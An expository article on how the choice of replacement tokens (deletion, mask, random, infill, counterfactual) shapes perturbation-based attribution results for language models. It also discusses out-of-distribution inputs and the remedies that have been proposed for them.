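# Choosing replacement tokens for perturbation experiments on language models

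## What a perturbation experiment measures

A perturbation experiment changes part of a language model's input text and records the effect on the output. If swapping one word makes the model change its answer, the experimenter takes that as evidence that the answer depended on the word. Researchers used the same idea on other kinds of model long before language models became popular. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) collected 26 explanation methods that simulate the absence of part of the input and look at what the model does without it.

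Most models, including language models, cannot run on an input with a missing part, so the experimenter has to simulate the word's absence. They can replace the word with something else or delete it and join the text on either side. This choice changes the result, often by a lot.

### Tokens, embeddings and predictions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a vocabulary, the fixed list of all the tokens it can read or produce. Common words usually get a token of their own and rarer ones break into pieces: Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, mention that the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Vocabularies have grown over the years. Google's BERT had 30,000 tokens in 2018, while Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Solar Open Technical Report*, list 196,608 for their own model and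 200,019 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. (So a token drawn blindly from a current vocabulary has roughly a one in 200,000 chance of being any particular word.)

The model looks up each token in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The row is the token's embedding, a long list of numbers, and tokens that occur in similar ways tend to have similar rows. A stack of layers then revises these vectors step by step, and at each step a mechanism called attention lets one position draw on others. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token:

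$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

where $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were, so a single logit has no absolute scale, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out. The gap between two logits does have a meaning. It equals $\ln(P(a)/P(b))$, the log of how many times likelier one answer is than its rival, and researchers call it the logit difference.

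The model generates a longer answer one token at a time, appending each token to the input before running again. The probability of the whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) explains this with the prompt "The capital of Germany is".

That describes models trained to predict the next token, which include the GPT family and most current chatbots. BERT was trained to fill gaps instead. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens in each training text at random and trained the model to recover them from the words on both sides. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token from the vocabulary, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. So 12% of all the tokens BERT saw in this training were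 masks and 1.5% were random tokens.

BERT's training inputs included many mask tokens and some random replacement words. A next-token model trains on ordinary text without marked gaps, so nothing in that training gives a mask token the meaning "unknown word". In BERT, replacing a token can also affect the model's internal values at positions on both sides of it. In a next-token model, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so changing the fourth token leaves the internal values for the first three unchanged.

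### The perturbation effect

Write the input as a sequence of tokens $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and let $f(x)$ be the output score of interest, for example the probability of a certain answer. Write $x_{i \leftarrow t'}$ for the same input with token $t'$ at position $i$. The replacement distribution $q$ is the rule that says which substitutes may appear there and with what probability. The perturbation effect of position $i$ is then

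$$\Delta_i(q) = f(x) - \sum_{t'} q(t')\, f(x_{i \leftarrow t'})$$

or, in words, the original score minus the average score after replacement. A positive effect means that the original token supported the answer more than its substitutes do on average. A negative one means that the answer did better without it. If the experimenter always uses the same substitute, $q$ puts all its weight on that one token and the average has a single term. Deleting the token, or overwriting its embedding with zeros, strictly falls outside the formula, since neither "nothing" nor a row of zeros is a vocabulary entry, but the subtraction works the same way.

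This example uses the prompt "The capital of France is" and the target "Paris". We assume that every word is one token, so "France" is at position 4. The probabilities below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Token at position 4 | P(Paris) | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| France (original) | 0.90 | |
| Italy | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Spain | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Gaul | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| first random token | 0.02 | 0.88 |
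| second random token | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| third random token | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The effect is 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89 if "Italy" is the only substitute, and 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 if "Gaul" is. If the substitute is instead one of the three random tokens, each equally likely, the average score after replacement is (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.14, so the effect is 0.90 − 0.14 = 0.76.

The importance of "France" to this prediction has no definite value until the replacement distribution $q$ is specified. All three numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. The 0.89 is how much the answer depends on *which* country the prompt names, given that it names one. The 0.30 is how much of the answer is lost when an old name for much the same territory replaces the modern one. The 0.76 combines the effect of losing the country with any other effects of putting a stray token in the middle of a sentence.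 Other choices of $q$ can give other values. If $q$ picks "Italy" with probability $w$ and "Gaul" otherwise, the effect is $0.30 + 0.59w$, which can be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.89 depending on $w$.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make this point more generally in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Tokens can only be important compared with some input that lacks them, and the experimenter supplies that input, yet people often present importance scores without mentioning any alternative input.

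The measured effect can also change if $q$ sometimes returns the original token, which can easily happen when a language model proposes words that fit the gap. If $q$ returns "France" half the time and "Italy" the other half, the effect falls from 0.89 to 0.445, although the model has not changed. Some methods prevent this. In Covert and colleagues' account of LIME, a popular explanation method, the version for tabular data replaces a categorical value only with values that differ from the original.

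The choice of $f$ also needs to be stated. Many experiments use log-probabilities instead of probabilities. The swap to "Italy" lowers the log-probability by $\ln(0.90/0.01) \approx 4.50$, and the swap to "Gaul" lowers it by about 0.41. The effect of "Italy" is now eleven times that of "Gaul", compared with three times on the probability scale. The average effect of the random tokens is about 2.37, a little over half that of "Italy", compared with 85% on the probability scale. The order of the three effects stays the same here, but their proportions change, so a statement such as "twice as important" depends on the scale as well as on the substitutes.

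### The choices on offer

The table lists the usual replacements for a single token, with "France" as the example.

| Replacement | What takes the place of "France" | What it holds fixed | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | The other words and their order | The length of the input, the position of every later token, usually the grammar |
| Placeholder | A mask token, a padding token or a zero vector | Length and positions | The word gives way to a symbol that ordinary text may never contain |
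| Uniform random token | Any vocabulary entry, all equally likely | Length and positions | Meaning, word class, usually the grammar, sometimes the language |
| Random token of the same part of speech | Another noun, such as "Susan" or "ladder" | Length, positions and rough grammar | Meaning and topic |
| Infill | A language model's guess at the gap, such as "Texas" or "Italy" | Length, positions and fit with the surrounding words | Whatever the surrounding words leave open |
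| Nearest neighbour | A token with a similar embedding, perhaps "Gaul" | Length, positions and much of the original meaning | Shades of meaning, spelling or usage |
| Matched counterpart | "Italy", chosen by hand or from a list of countries | Length, positions, sentence pattern and kind of word | One chosen fact |

Recent work uses nearly all of these, and "removal" can refer to quite different operations. The simplest form of deletion cuts the token out and moves the rest of the sentence up. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) instead leaves the token in the sequence and blocks every later step from attending to it, which avoids the shift in positions. Placeholders vary too. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that read images and text, replaces question tokens with the padding token, normally used to bring short inputs up to a common length. *XU-RS* (2026)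 sets the token's embedding to zero and keeps the sequence length unchanged. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) picks a mask token for each model it studies, while acknowledging that every way of masking has a weakness.

Random tokens can serve as a control. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) studies an attack that searches for the most harmful substitutions, and pairs each successful one with a uniformly random token at the same position. This comparison separates the harm caused by the choice of token from the harm caused by any change at that position. A method called ReAgent instead repeatedly replaces each token with plausible alternatives and measures the change in the score. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which describes ReAgent and competing methods, advises comparing methods only under identical perturbations.

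Covert and colleagues count a feature as removed only if the result no longer depends on what the feature was. A fixed placeholder meets this definition because the model sees the same thing whether the prompt said "France" or "Italy". A uniform random draw also meets it. A nearest neighbour does not, because the neighbours of "France" differ from those of "Italy", so the substitute leaks information about the word it replaced. A same-part-of-speech draw leaks the word class, and a matched counterpart reveals at least that the original was a country. This leakage is not a defect if the experimenter wants to know what the model does with one particular fact, but it means that a low score from a near-synonym cannot show that the model ignores the word.

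### What the scores are for

Perturbation experiments can be used to compute an attribution, which is a set of scores measuring how much each token of an input contributed to an output. The simplest method computes the perturbation effect at each position in turn. Captum, an open-source library from Meta, offers this method among others. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) demonstrate the library on a prompt that introduces Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and stops just before listing his hobbies. They recommend substitutes that keep the sentence natural, such as Seattle for Palm Coast, and let the user replace "Dave" with either "Sarah" or a random draw from a list of common first names. They also advise against perturbing the token "Palm" by itself, since that would produce a Florida city that does not exist. In their results,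 "Dave" has a score of +0.47 for golfing and −0.45 for cooking, averaged over many combinations of swapped and unswapped features. These scores measure the effect of "Dave" relative to other names, and replacing the name with a padding token would have measured a different effect.

Scoring tokens one at a time can overlook the influence of redundant tokens, whatever the choice of $q$. If the prompt is "France is in Europe. The capital of France is", replacing the first "France" may not change the score because the second is still there. Ferrando and colleagues give the usual interpretation, that a token has no influence if removing it leaves the score unchanged. That interpretation is too strong when tokens are redundant, and Miglani and colleagues warn that single replacements can miss interactions between features.

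The other use is to locate the internal components that affect the model's answer. In activation patching, experimenters copy internal values from a run on one prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", into a run on a closely matched one, such as "The Colosseum is in", and check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model relied on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. An attribution that highlights "France" would look right to readers even if the model had produced "Paris" only because "Paris" often follows "capital". Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement should be kept out of tests of faithfulness. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter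 of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model and will fail on some input.

The two standard tests come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when the experimenter removes the tokens the attribution ranks highest. A large drop is a good sign for the attribution. Sufficiency is the drop when the experimenter keeps only those tokens and removes everything else, and a small drop is a good sign.

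Comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests are themselves perturbation experiments on groups of tokens, so their results also depend on what replaces those tokens. DeYoung and colleagues delete the tokens, while Hase and colleagues rewrite both formulas with an explicit replacement function. If an attribution for the running example selects only "France", its comprehensiveness is 0.89 when "Italy" replaces that token and 0.30 when "Gaul" does. The sufficiency test changes more of the input, because it keeps "France" and removes or replaces the other four tokens. In the Copenhagen doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) recommends treating the two measures as narrow diagnostic tests, partly because the edited inputs may no longer resemble anything the model was trained on.

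## Out-of-distribution inputs and why they can mislead

A language model returns a score for any sequence of tokens, including sequences that nobody would write. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD). If a replacement produces one, part of the perturbation effect may come from the oddness of the new input rather than from the missing word.

### Defining and detecting OOD inputs

Hase and colleagues count an input as OOD if it does not come from the distribution of the data used to train the model. If the model was fine-tuned (trained further on a particular task), they use the distribution of the fine-tuning data.

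An input can be new without being out-of-distribution (OOD). Nearly every long prompt is a sequence that was not in the model's training data, but most prompts are the kind of text that was. For example, "The capital of Italy is" would be ordinary even if that exact string were missing from the data, while "The capital of ladder is" would be OOD.

BERT's original training data contained many mask tokens, but the data for a typical classification task contain none, so a masked sentence resembles the original training data but not the fine-tuning data. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that faithfulness tests also mask up to 100% of the tokens, far more than BERT's original training did. They think it likely that fine-tuning makes a model forget what the mask token meant.

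Experimenters cannot look up how probable a text was under the training distribution, so they rely on indirect tests. One test uses likelihood. A next-token model assigns a probability to a whole text, and the negative log-likelihood

$$\mathrm{NLL}(x) = -\sum_{i} \ln P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

is large when the model finds the text surprising. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, computed it for 200 original examples per dataset, took the 99th percentile as a threshold and classed any edited text above it as OOD. (About 1% of the originals fail by construction.) They chose likelihood because they expected replacements to change the style of a text, which researchers call a background shift. The alternative is a semantic shift, where the text belongs to a class the model never learned, and likelihood is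 worse at detecting that.

Whether masked text counts as OOD depends heavily on which model computes the likelihood. With a version of Gemma-2b fine-tuned for sentiment classification, hardly any masked text counted as OOD, while with an instruction-tuned version nearly all of it did. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuned models are more resilient to corrupted input. I am wary of that conclusion because they also cite evidence that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language a model needs to detect odd text.

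 A low OOD rate for a fine-tuned model could therefore mean only that the detector has stopped working.

Another test measures how much accuracy a classifier loses on the edited inputs. The loss is hard to interpret when some of the text remains, because nobody knows how well a good model should do with it. But if the experimenter masks every token, only the length of the text remains, and the model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Madsen and colleagues found that RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, did worse than that after ordinary fine-tuning. Missing information cannot explain a score below this baseline, so the strange input must have pushed the model towards wrong answers.

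Madsen and colleagues also test for OOD inputs using the model's internal values, with a method called MaSF that was originally developed for image models. MaSF records these values on validation data to estimate the usual range of each one. For a new input, each internal value gets a p-value, which is small if the internal value is extreme compared with the validation data. MaSF combines these p-values into one for the input, and Madsen and colleagues then combine the results into one for the whole masked test set. A final p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of OOD inputs, but a higher one does not prove that the inputs are ordinary, because that is the null hypothesis, which a test can only reject or fail to reject.

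These tests can disagree. On bAbI-2, a synthetic question-answering dataset, a model trained with masks performed acceptably on fully masked inputs, but MaSF flagged those inputs as out-of-distribution. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the small number of fully masked texts in the validation data. A test of the text alone would also miss some cases, since activation patching can push internal values out of their usual range even when both prompts are ordinary.

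### Two arguments against OOD inputs

The best-known argument comes from image classification. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, examine the common practice of removing the pixels that an attribution ranks highest and recording the fall in accuracy. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Machine learning assumes that training data and test data come from the same distribution.
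2. Images with missing pixels come from a different distribution.
3. A change of distribution can lower accuracy by itself, even if the missing pixels carried little information.
4. So a fall in accuracy does not show that the missing pixels were informative.

They tested the third premise with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on photographs from ImageNet. The model classified 76.68% of intact images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new models from scratch on images altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. Retraining therefore recovered about 63 of the 76 points that the original model had lost, which shows that the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of what a classifier needs.

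Hooker and colleagues also ran a small artificial experiment, which I think supports a different conclusion from theirs.

Hooker and colleagues generated data with sixteen features, only four of which depend on the answer, and fitted a linear model by least squares. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve that don't depend on the answer. The original model's accuracy dropped quickly, while the accuracy of retrained models held steady until the other four features started to be removed. They treat the early drop as a failure of the test without retraining. But the original model did rely on the twelve features, because all sixteen share a noise term and a least-squares model uses the twelve to subtract that noise from the other four. The test without retraining was therefore better for finding out what the original model uses.

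Hase and colleagues make a similar objection in general terms. They argue that when replacing features changes a single trained model's prediction, the replacement is unambiguously the cause. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would be a different model. This argument seems right within its scope. Hooker and colleagues ask whether the features carry information about the label, whereas an attribution for one model is supposed to show what that model's output depends on.

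Hase and colleagues still think OOD inputs are a problem, for a different reason:

1. People expect an attribution to show how the model has learned to treat features as evidence for or against an answer.
2. An attribution based on replacement depends on the model's output for the altered input.
3. If the altered input is OOD, the training data did little to determine that output. The random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, has more influence, and so does the model's prior, meaning the tendencies it has before it learns from the data.
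4. So the attribution partly reflects the seed and the prior, which is not what people take it to show.

They call such an explanation "socially misaligned", a term they borrow from Jacovi and Goldberg.

Their example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative from a sentiment dictionary. To explain a prediction, the experimenter replaces the word with the mask token. Every input then becomes the same one-token text, so every explanation depends on the model's output for a text that isn't in the dictionary and that the model was never trained to classify.

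For example, suppose a model gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive and "decent" 0.70. If it gives the bare mask token 0.50, the perturbation effects are 0.45 and 0.20. Suppose a second model, trained with another random seed, gives both words the same probabilities but gives the mask token 0.80. The effects become 0.15 and −0.10, so "decent" looks like evidence against a positive classification, even though both models give the word the same probability.

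The first premise is an assumption about readers, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that different groups may interpret these explanations differently. The third is a matter of degree, because seeds also affect a model's answers to ordinary inputs, and BERT's original training had given the mask token some meaning before the dictionary was introduced. The argument also has little force for someone testing how a model handles garbled text, because they want to measure its response to strange inputs.

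### Five ways of removing tokens

Hase and colleagues compared five replacement methods to find which produce the fewest OOD inputs. They trained ten BERT-Base and ten RoBERTa-Base models, each with a different random seed, on each of two tasks. In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SST-2, it decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. They then used each method to remove a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. Because the choice of positions did not depend on the method, they attribute differences in accuracy to how OOD each method's inputs are.

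| Method | What it does with a removed token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | Leaves it in place but stops other positions attending to it | Among the best two |
| Mask token | Puts the mask token in its place | Among the best two |
| Deletion | Cuts it out and closes the gap | Up to 4.72 points behind attention masking (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | Sets its embedding to zeros | Up to 10.45 points behind the mask token (BERT, SST-2) |
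| Marginalising | Fills the gap with a language model's guesses and averages the predictions | Regularly more than 10 points behind the best method |

The best method beat the third-best by at most 1.61 points on SNLI and 2.42 on SST-2 for BERT, but by up to 5.48 and 4.72 points, respectively, for RoBERTa. Hase and colleagues recommend attention masking or the mask token for models with ordinary training.

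The ranking of the placeholders makes sense for these models, since both were trained with mask tokens and no word has an embedding of zeros. Deleting a word also shifts the position of every word after it, which attention masking does not do. The recommendation may not apply to next-token models.

The poor result for marginalising is much harder to interpret, partly because the comparison was uneven. According to the supplement to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods*, the other four methods used ten random sets of removed positions per input and took the majority vote of the ten predictions as the answer. Marginalising used only one set because it was so slow. Even with 80% of tokens removed each time, a given token survives in at least one of ten versions with probability $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$. The vote could therefore draw on most of the original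 tokens, while marginalising had only a fifth of them.

A deeper problem with using accuracy to measure how out-of-distribution an input is is that a fluent substitute can change the correct label. Hase and colleagues score every prediction against the original label. If "a superb film" becomes "a dreadful film", a model that answers "negative" is right, but the test counts its answer as an error. If "France" becomes "Italy" in "The capital of France is", the correct continuation is "Rome", but it would count as an error if the expected answer were still "Paris". A placeholder doesn't add evidence for a different label, so the comparison among the other four methods is more trustworthy.

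The proxy can also fail in the opposite direction. A near-synonym keeps most of the original meaning, so accuracy would stay high even if the new word made the sentence awkward. Likelihood and accuracy tests can also give opposite results. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained language models to rewrite the masked parts of a text to change its label, and the results mostly passed their likelihood test, but successful rewrites would have very low accuracy against the original label. The low score for marginalising is therefore weak evidence that its inputs were unnatural.

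### Training on incomplete inputs

One can also train the model to handle missing tokens, rather than look for a better replacement. In their version, called counterfactual training, Hase and colleagues pair each text in a training batch with a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens.

Training on masked texts gives the model's output on an incomplete text a definite meaning. If the model minimises the usual training loss, it should learn to output the probability of each label given the remaining tokens. In the sentiment dictionary example, training on fully masked words would push the output for the mask token towards the share of positive words in the dictionary. The reference point for every explanation would then come from the data, and changing the random seed should matter much less.

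Counterfactual training made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on SNLI inputs with missing tokens. It also removed nearly all the differences between replacement methods, although attention masking still beat the zero vector by 2.23 points when 80% of the tokens were missing. Hase and colleagues left marginalising out of this comparison because it required too much computation to use during training. On intact texts, average accuracy over six datasets fell by only 0.7 points. The largest drop, from 58.81% to 57.35%, was on a dataset of medical evidence, and accuracy on the fact-checking dataset FEVER did not fall.

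The explanation scores changed much more. Hase and colleagues searched at random for the set of tokens whose removal most reduced the model's confidence, and measured comprehensiveness. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it was 55.78 points for the ordinary model and 31.62 for the counterfactually trained one. They argue that OOD inputs make it easy to find removals that push the model's confidence to an extreme, which inflates the ordinary model's score. But training on fragments may also make a model depend less on any particular token, in which case some of the gap would reflect a real difference between the models.

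Their sufficiency result on SNLI is better evidence for their view. When the search kept only a few well-chosen tokens, the ordinary model was slightly more confident than it had been with the whole text, while the counterfactually trained model's confidence fell by 15.38 points. Training on fragments should help a model cope with them, so greater robustness does not explain the drop. We would expect this drop if the model had learned how little a few words reveal.

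Someone about to fine-tune a classifier can use counterfactual training, deploy the resulting model and explain that model. But if a model is already in use, the method produces a second model, whose explanations may not apply to the original. Hase and colleagues also do not claim to have eliminated the influence of the seed.

Madsen and colleagues take the first route deliberately, leaving half of each training batch intact and masking the other half at rates between 0% and 100%. Across 16 datasets, this did not reduce RoBERTa's average accuracy on intact text, though training took up to about twice as many passes through the data and was sometimes unstable on the synthetic bAbI tasks. They then masked the tokens that various attributions ranked highest and ran MaSF on the masked inputs. This check is important because the training procedure masks positions at random, while an attribution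 selects specific ones. Only the models trained with masks passed consistently.

Their procedure builds on RoBERTa's pretraining with mask tokens, so it does not carry over directly to next-token models. They suggest randomly adding mask tokens to such a model's input during training while it continues to predict the next token. They also mention an option that takes less work for instruction-tuned models: explaining in the prompt that a marker such as "[REDACTED]" stands for missing text.

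Hooker and colleagues' own solution, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), moves further from the original model by training new ones. They remove the pixels that an attribution ranks highest in every training and test image, then train five models from scratch for each attribution method and level of removal. They acknowledge that the attribution does not describe these new models, but they think that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been unimportant, or other pixels may have carried the same information.

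ROAR can rank attribution methods over a whole dataset, but it cannot check the explanation of a single prediction. Madsen and colleagues add that ROAR leaks the correct label into the new training data, because the choice of what to remove depends on that label. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent blurriness bias in ROAR's scores.

For next-token models, the clearest demonstration that missing information and strange inputs have separate effects comes from O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*. They trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 from scratch on Wikipedia text. Some models had an extra 512 tokens of earlier context, some did not, and others had a damaged version of it, for example with everything except the nouns deleted. If $L$ is a model's average negative log-likelihood per token on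 new text, the share of usable information that the damage destroys is

$$A = \frac{L_{\text{damaged}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

For example, if the loss were 4.20 without the extra context, 4.15 with it and 4.16 with only its nouns, then $A$ would be $(4.16 - 4.15)/(4.20 - 4.15) = 20\%$. Each loss comes from a model trained on that kind of context, so the format is never unfamiliar at test time.

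The real figure for nouns was also 20%, measured over the first 256 tokens after the damaged passage. Keeping verbs as well reduced the loss to 13%, while shuffling all the words caused a 41% loss. O'Connor and Andreas then gave damaged contexts to a model trained on ordinary text, with some padding included in training so that padding tokens would not be new to it. Deleting words hurt this model's predictions badly, even though the earlier experiment had shown that most of the useful information was still there. Shuffling words within groups of three did relatively little harm in either experiment.

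These results support Hooker and colleagues' third premise in this setting, but they do not justify using the retrained figure to explain an existing model. The 20% is how much performance a model of this type loses if it can learn to work with nouns alone. A model without that training may depend heavily on the deleted words, and the test without retraining measures the combined effect of that dependence and the model's reaction to the broken format.

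### Correcting the output

More recently, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) proposes adjusting a model's scores, without changing its weights, to address missingness bias. The term comes from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain et al., 2022), which studied the effects of blacking out parts of images. Sridhar, Xue and Wong give the example of a brain-scan classifier that drifts towards "healthy" as parts of the image disappear, even when the tumour is still visible.

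To measure the bias, let $q_c$ be the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $p_c$ the share after removal. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

$$\text{Bias} = \sum_c p_c \ln \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

If a model splits intact inputs evenly between two classes and splits damaged ones 80 to 20, the bias is about 0.19. The bias is zero if the proportions stay the same, even if many individual predictions change.

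A model can have a bias above zero even when it guesses sensibly. Suppose 60% of intact inputs belong to one class and the experimenter removes every token. The model is then most accurate if it always predicts that class, which gives a bias of $\ln(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$. The measure counts only the top class, so it cannot distinguish a sensible guess from a distorted one.

Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, replaces the vector of logits $z$ that the model produces for a damaged input with $Wz + b$. They fit the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected output predicts the class that the model chose for the intact input. This is a convex problem, so standard optimisation finds the best correction of this form. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each proportion of missing features, because the size of the bias depends on how many are removed.

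For language, they tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of multiple-choice medical questions, replacing words with the string "UNKWORDS". The table gives the bias under each remedy, where lower is better.

| Remedy | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Deleting the words instead | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Fine-tuning on damaged inputs | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| Attention masking | 0.027 | 0.140 |
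| MCal | 0.0009 | 0.009 |

MCal reduced the bias by a factor of about 170 on MedQA and 21 on MedMCQA, while fine-tuning barely helped. Part of MCal's advantage comes from using separate corrections for different amounts of damage, since it usually did worse than retraining when it used a single correction. The comparison also favours MCal because it is designed specifically to restore the model's original classifications. More independent evidence comes from the brain scans, where two standard attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, got better sufficiency scores after the correction. Accuracy on intact inputs stayed about the same.

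Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected classifier is a new model, though it stays closer to the original than a retrained model would. Its internal computation is unchanged, and the correction is meant to reproduce the original model's answers, including its wrong ones. A perturbation effect then compares the model's answer on the full text with an estimate of that answer from the damaged text. But the correction hides how the uncorrected model responds to the placeholder, so these scores would mislead someone who plans to use the uncorrected model on incomplete inputs.

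The method needs access to logits, which some commercial models do not provide, and it suits tasks with few possible answers. $W$ and $b$ contain 20 numbers when there are four options, but would contain about 40 billion for next-token prediction over a vocabulary of 200,000. Sridhar and colleagues suggest restricting $W$ to its diagonal when there are many classes, which would reduce that total to 400,000.

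## Random tokens from the vocabulary

A random replacement is a token that the experimenter draws without regard to the surrounding text. In the simplest version every vocabulary entry has the same chance. *Using Interpretation Methods for Model Enhancement* (2024) writes this uniform distribution as

$$q(t') = \frac{1}{|V|}$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, and offers it next to a version in which BERT supplies the probabilities. The exact average would take one run of the model for every entry, or about 200,000 runs per position for a current model, so in practice experimenters draw a sample.

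### Other ways to draw at random

An experimenter can instead draw tokens in proportion to how often they occur in ordinary text. If token $t'$ occurs $c(t')$ times in some large corpus, then

$$q(t') = \frac{c(t')}{\sum_{v} c(v)}$$

Drawing tokens in proportion to their frequency in a corpus almost never inserts a token that the model hardly saw in training, provided the corpus resembles the training data. But it mostly inserts commas, line breaks and words like "the". *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports that single-byte tokens, which are mostly individual letters, digits and punctuation marks, make up 18% of the tokens in English web text when it is split into tokens by Qwen3.8's tokenizer. A uniform draw from that model's 248,320 vocabulary entries would produce a single-byte token about 0.1% of the time, because there are only 256 possible bytes.

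Frequency weighting also picks the original token more often than a uniform draw does. For a word that makes up 4% of the corpus, this shrinks the measured effect by 4% unless the experimenter excludes the original token.

Drawing a replacement from the same part of speech requires a list of tokens sorted by part of speech. Many tokens are fragments with no part of speech, so the list has to leave out much of the vocabulary. Narrower classes, such as first names, keep the sentence more natural and also preserve more information about the original token.

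### What a uniform draw inserts

A model's vocabulary contains word fragments as well as whole words. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The intermediate pieces stay in the vocabulary. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "rastructure", which the Qwen3.8-27B tokenizer builds on the way to "Infrastructure". A uniform draw is as likely to produce the fragment as the word. Some tokens contain only part of a character, since most non-English characters take several bytes.

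*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) lists a sample of the tokens shared by five models, including "river" and "world", but also "orio", "ifica", "ALSE" and "ategories". Vocabularies overlap little. Only 9,651 of Llama 3's 128,256 tokens are also in Llama 2's vocabulary. Sampling tokens uniformly at random therefore gives each model a different replacement distribution, which matters when comparing perturbation effects across models.

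Other languages and specialised text take up much of the rest of the vocabulary. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) looked for groups of related tokens in the output weights of three models. Gemma-2-2B had prominent groups of French adjectives and of English words in pre-nineteenth-century spelling, with the long s. Qwen2.5-1.5B had several groups of Korean characters, and GPT-OSS-120B had groups of Chinese characters, numbers and software terms. In the running example, a uniform draw could easily turn the prompt into "The capital of rastructure is", or put a Korean syllable where "France" was.

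Some tokens are nearly or entirely missing from the model's training data, because developers often build the tokenizer from one set of texts and train the model on another. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) calls these tokens under-trained. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a leading space), which is under-trained in GPT-J, a model that reuses GPT-2's tokenizer. In StarCoder2, a model for code, the paper traces several long tokens to a single document that repeats a string of Latin filler text to illustrate long variable names in Java.

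To find under-trained tokens, Land and Bartolo first ranked the vocabulary by signs in the embeddings, such as an unusually short input vector. They then tested the most suspicious 2% with repetitive prompts that would make the model very likely to produce a normal token. They confirmed a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt. They found 49 such tokens in GPT-2 Medium, 200 in GPT-J, 556 in Llama 3 8B and 3,161 in Gemma 2B. Confirmed tokens usually made up 0.1% to 1% of a model's vocabulary. These counts exclude partial characters and tokens that no text can produce, but a uniform draw can still insert both.

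Tang and colleagues used a much looser definition and got much higher percentages. They asked ten models to repeat each token in the vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one test on 11.9% to 19.5% of tokens, and failed to repeat 6.8% to 9.6%. Llama 3.1 8B failed to repeat 9.1% of its vocabulary, about twenty times the share that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size.

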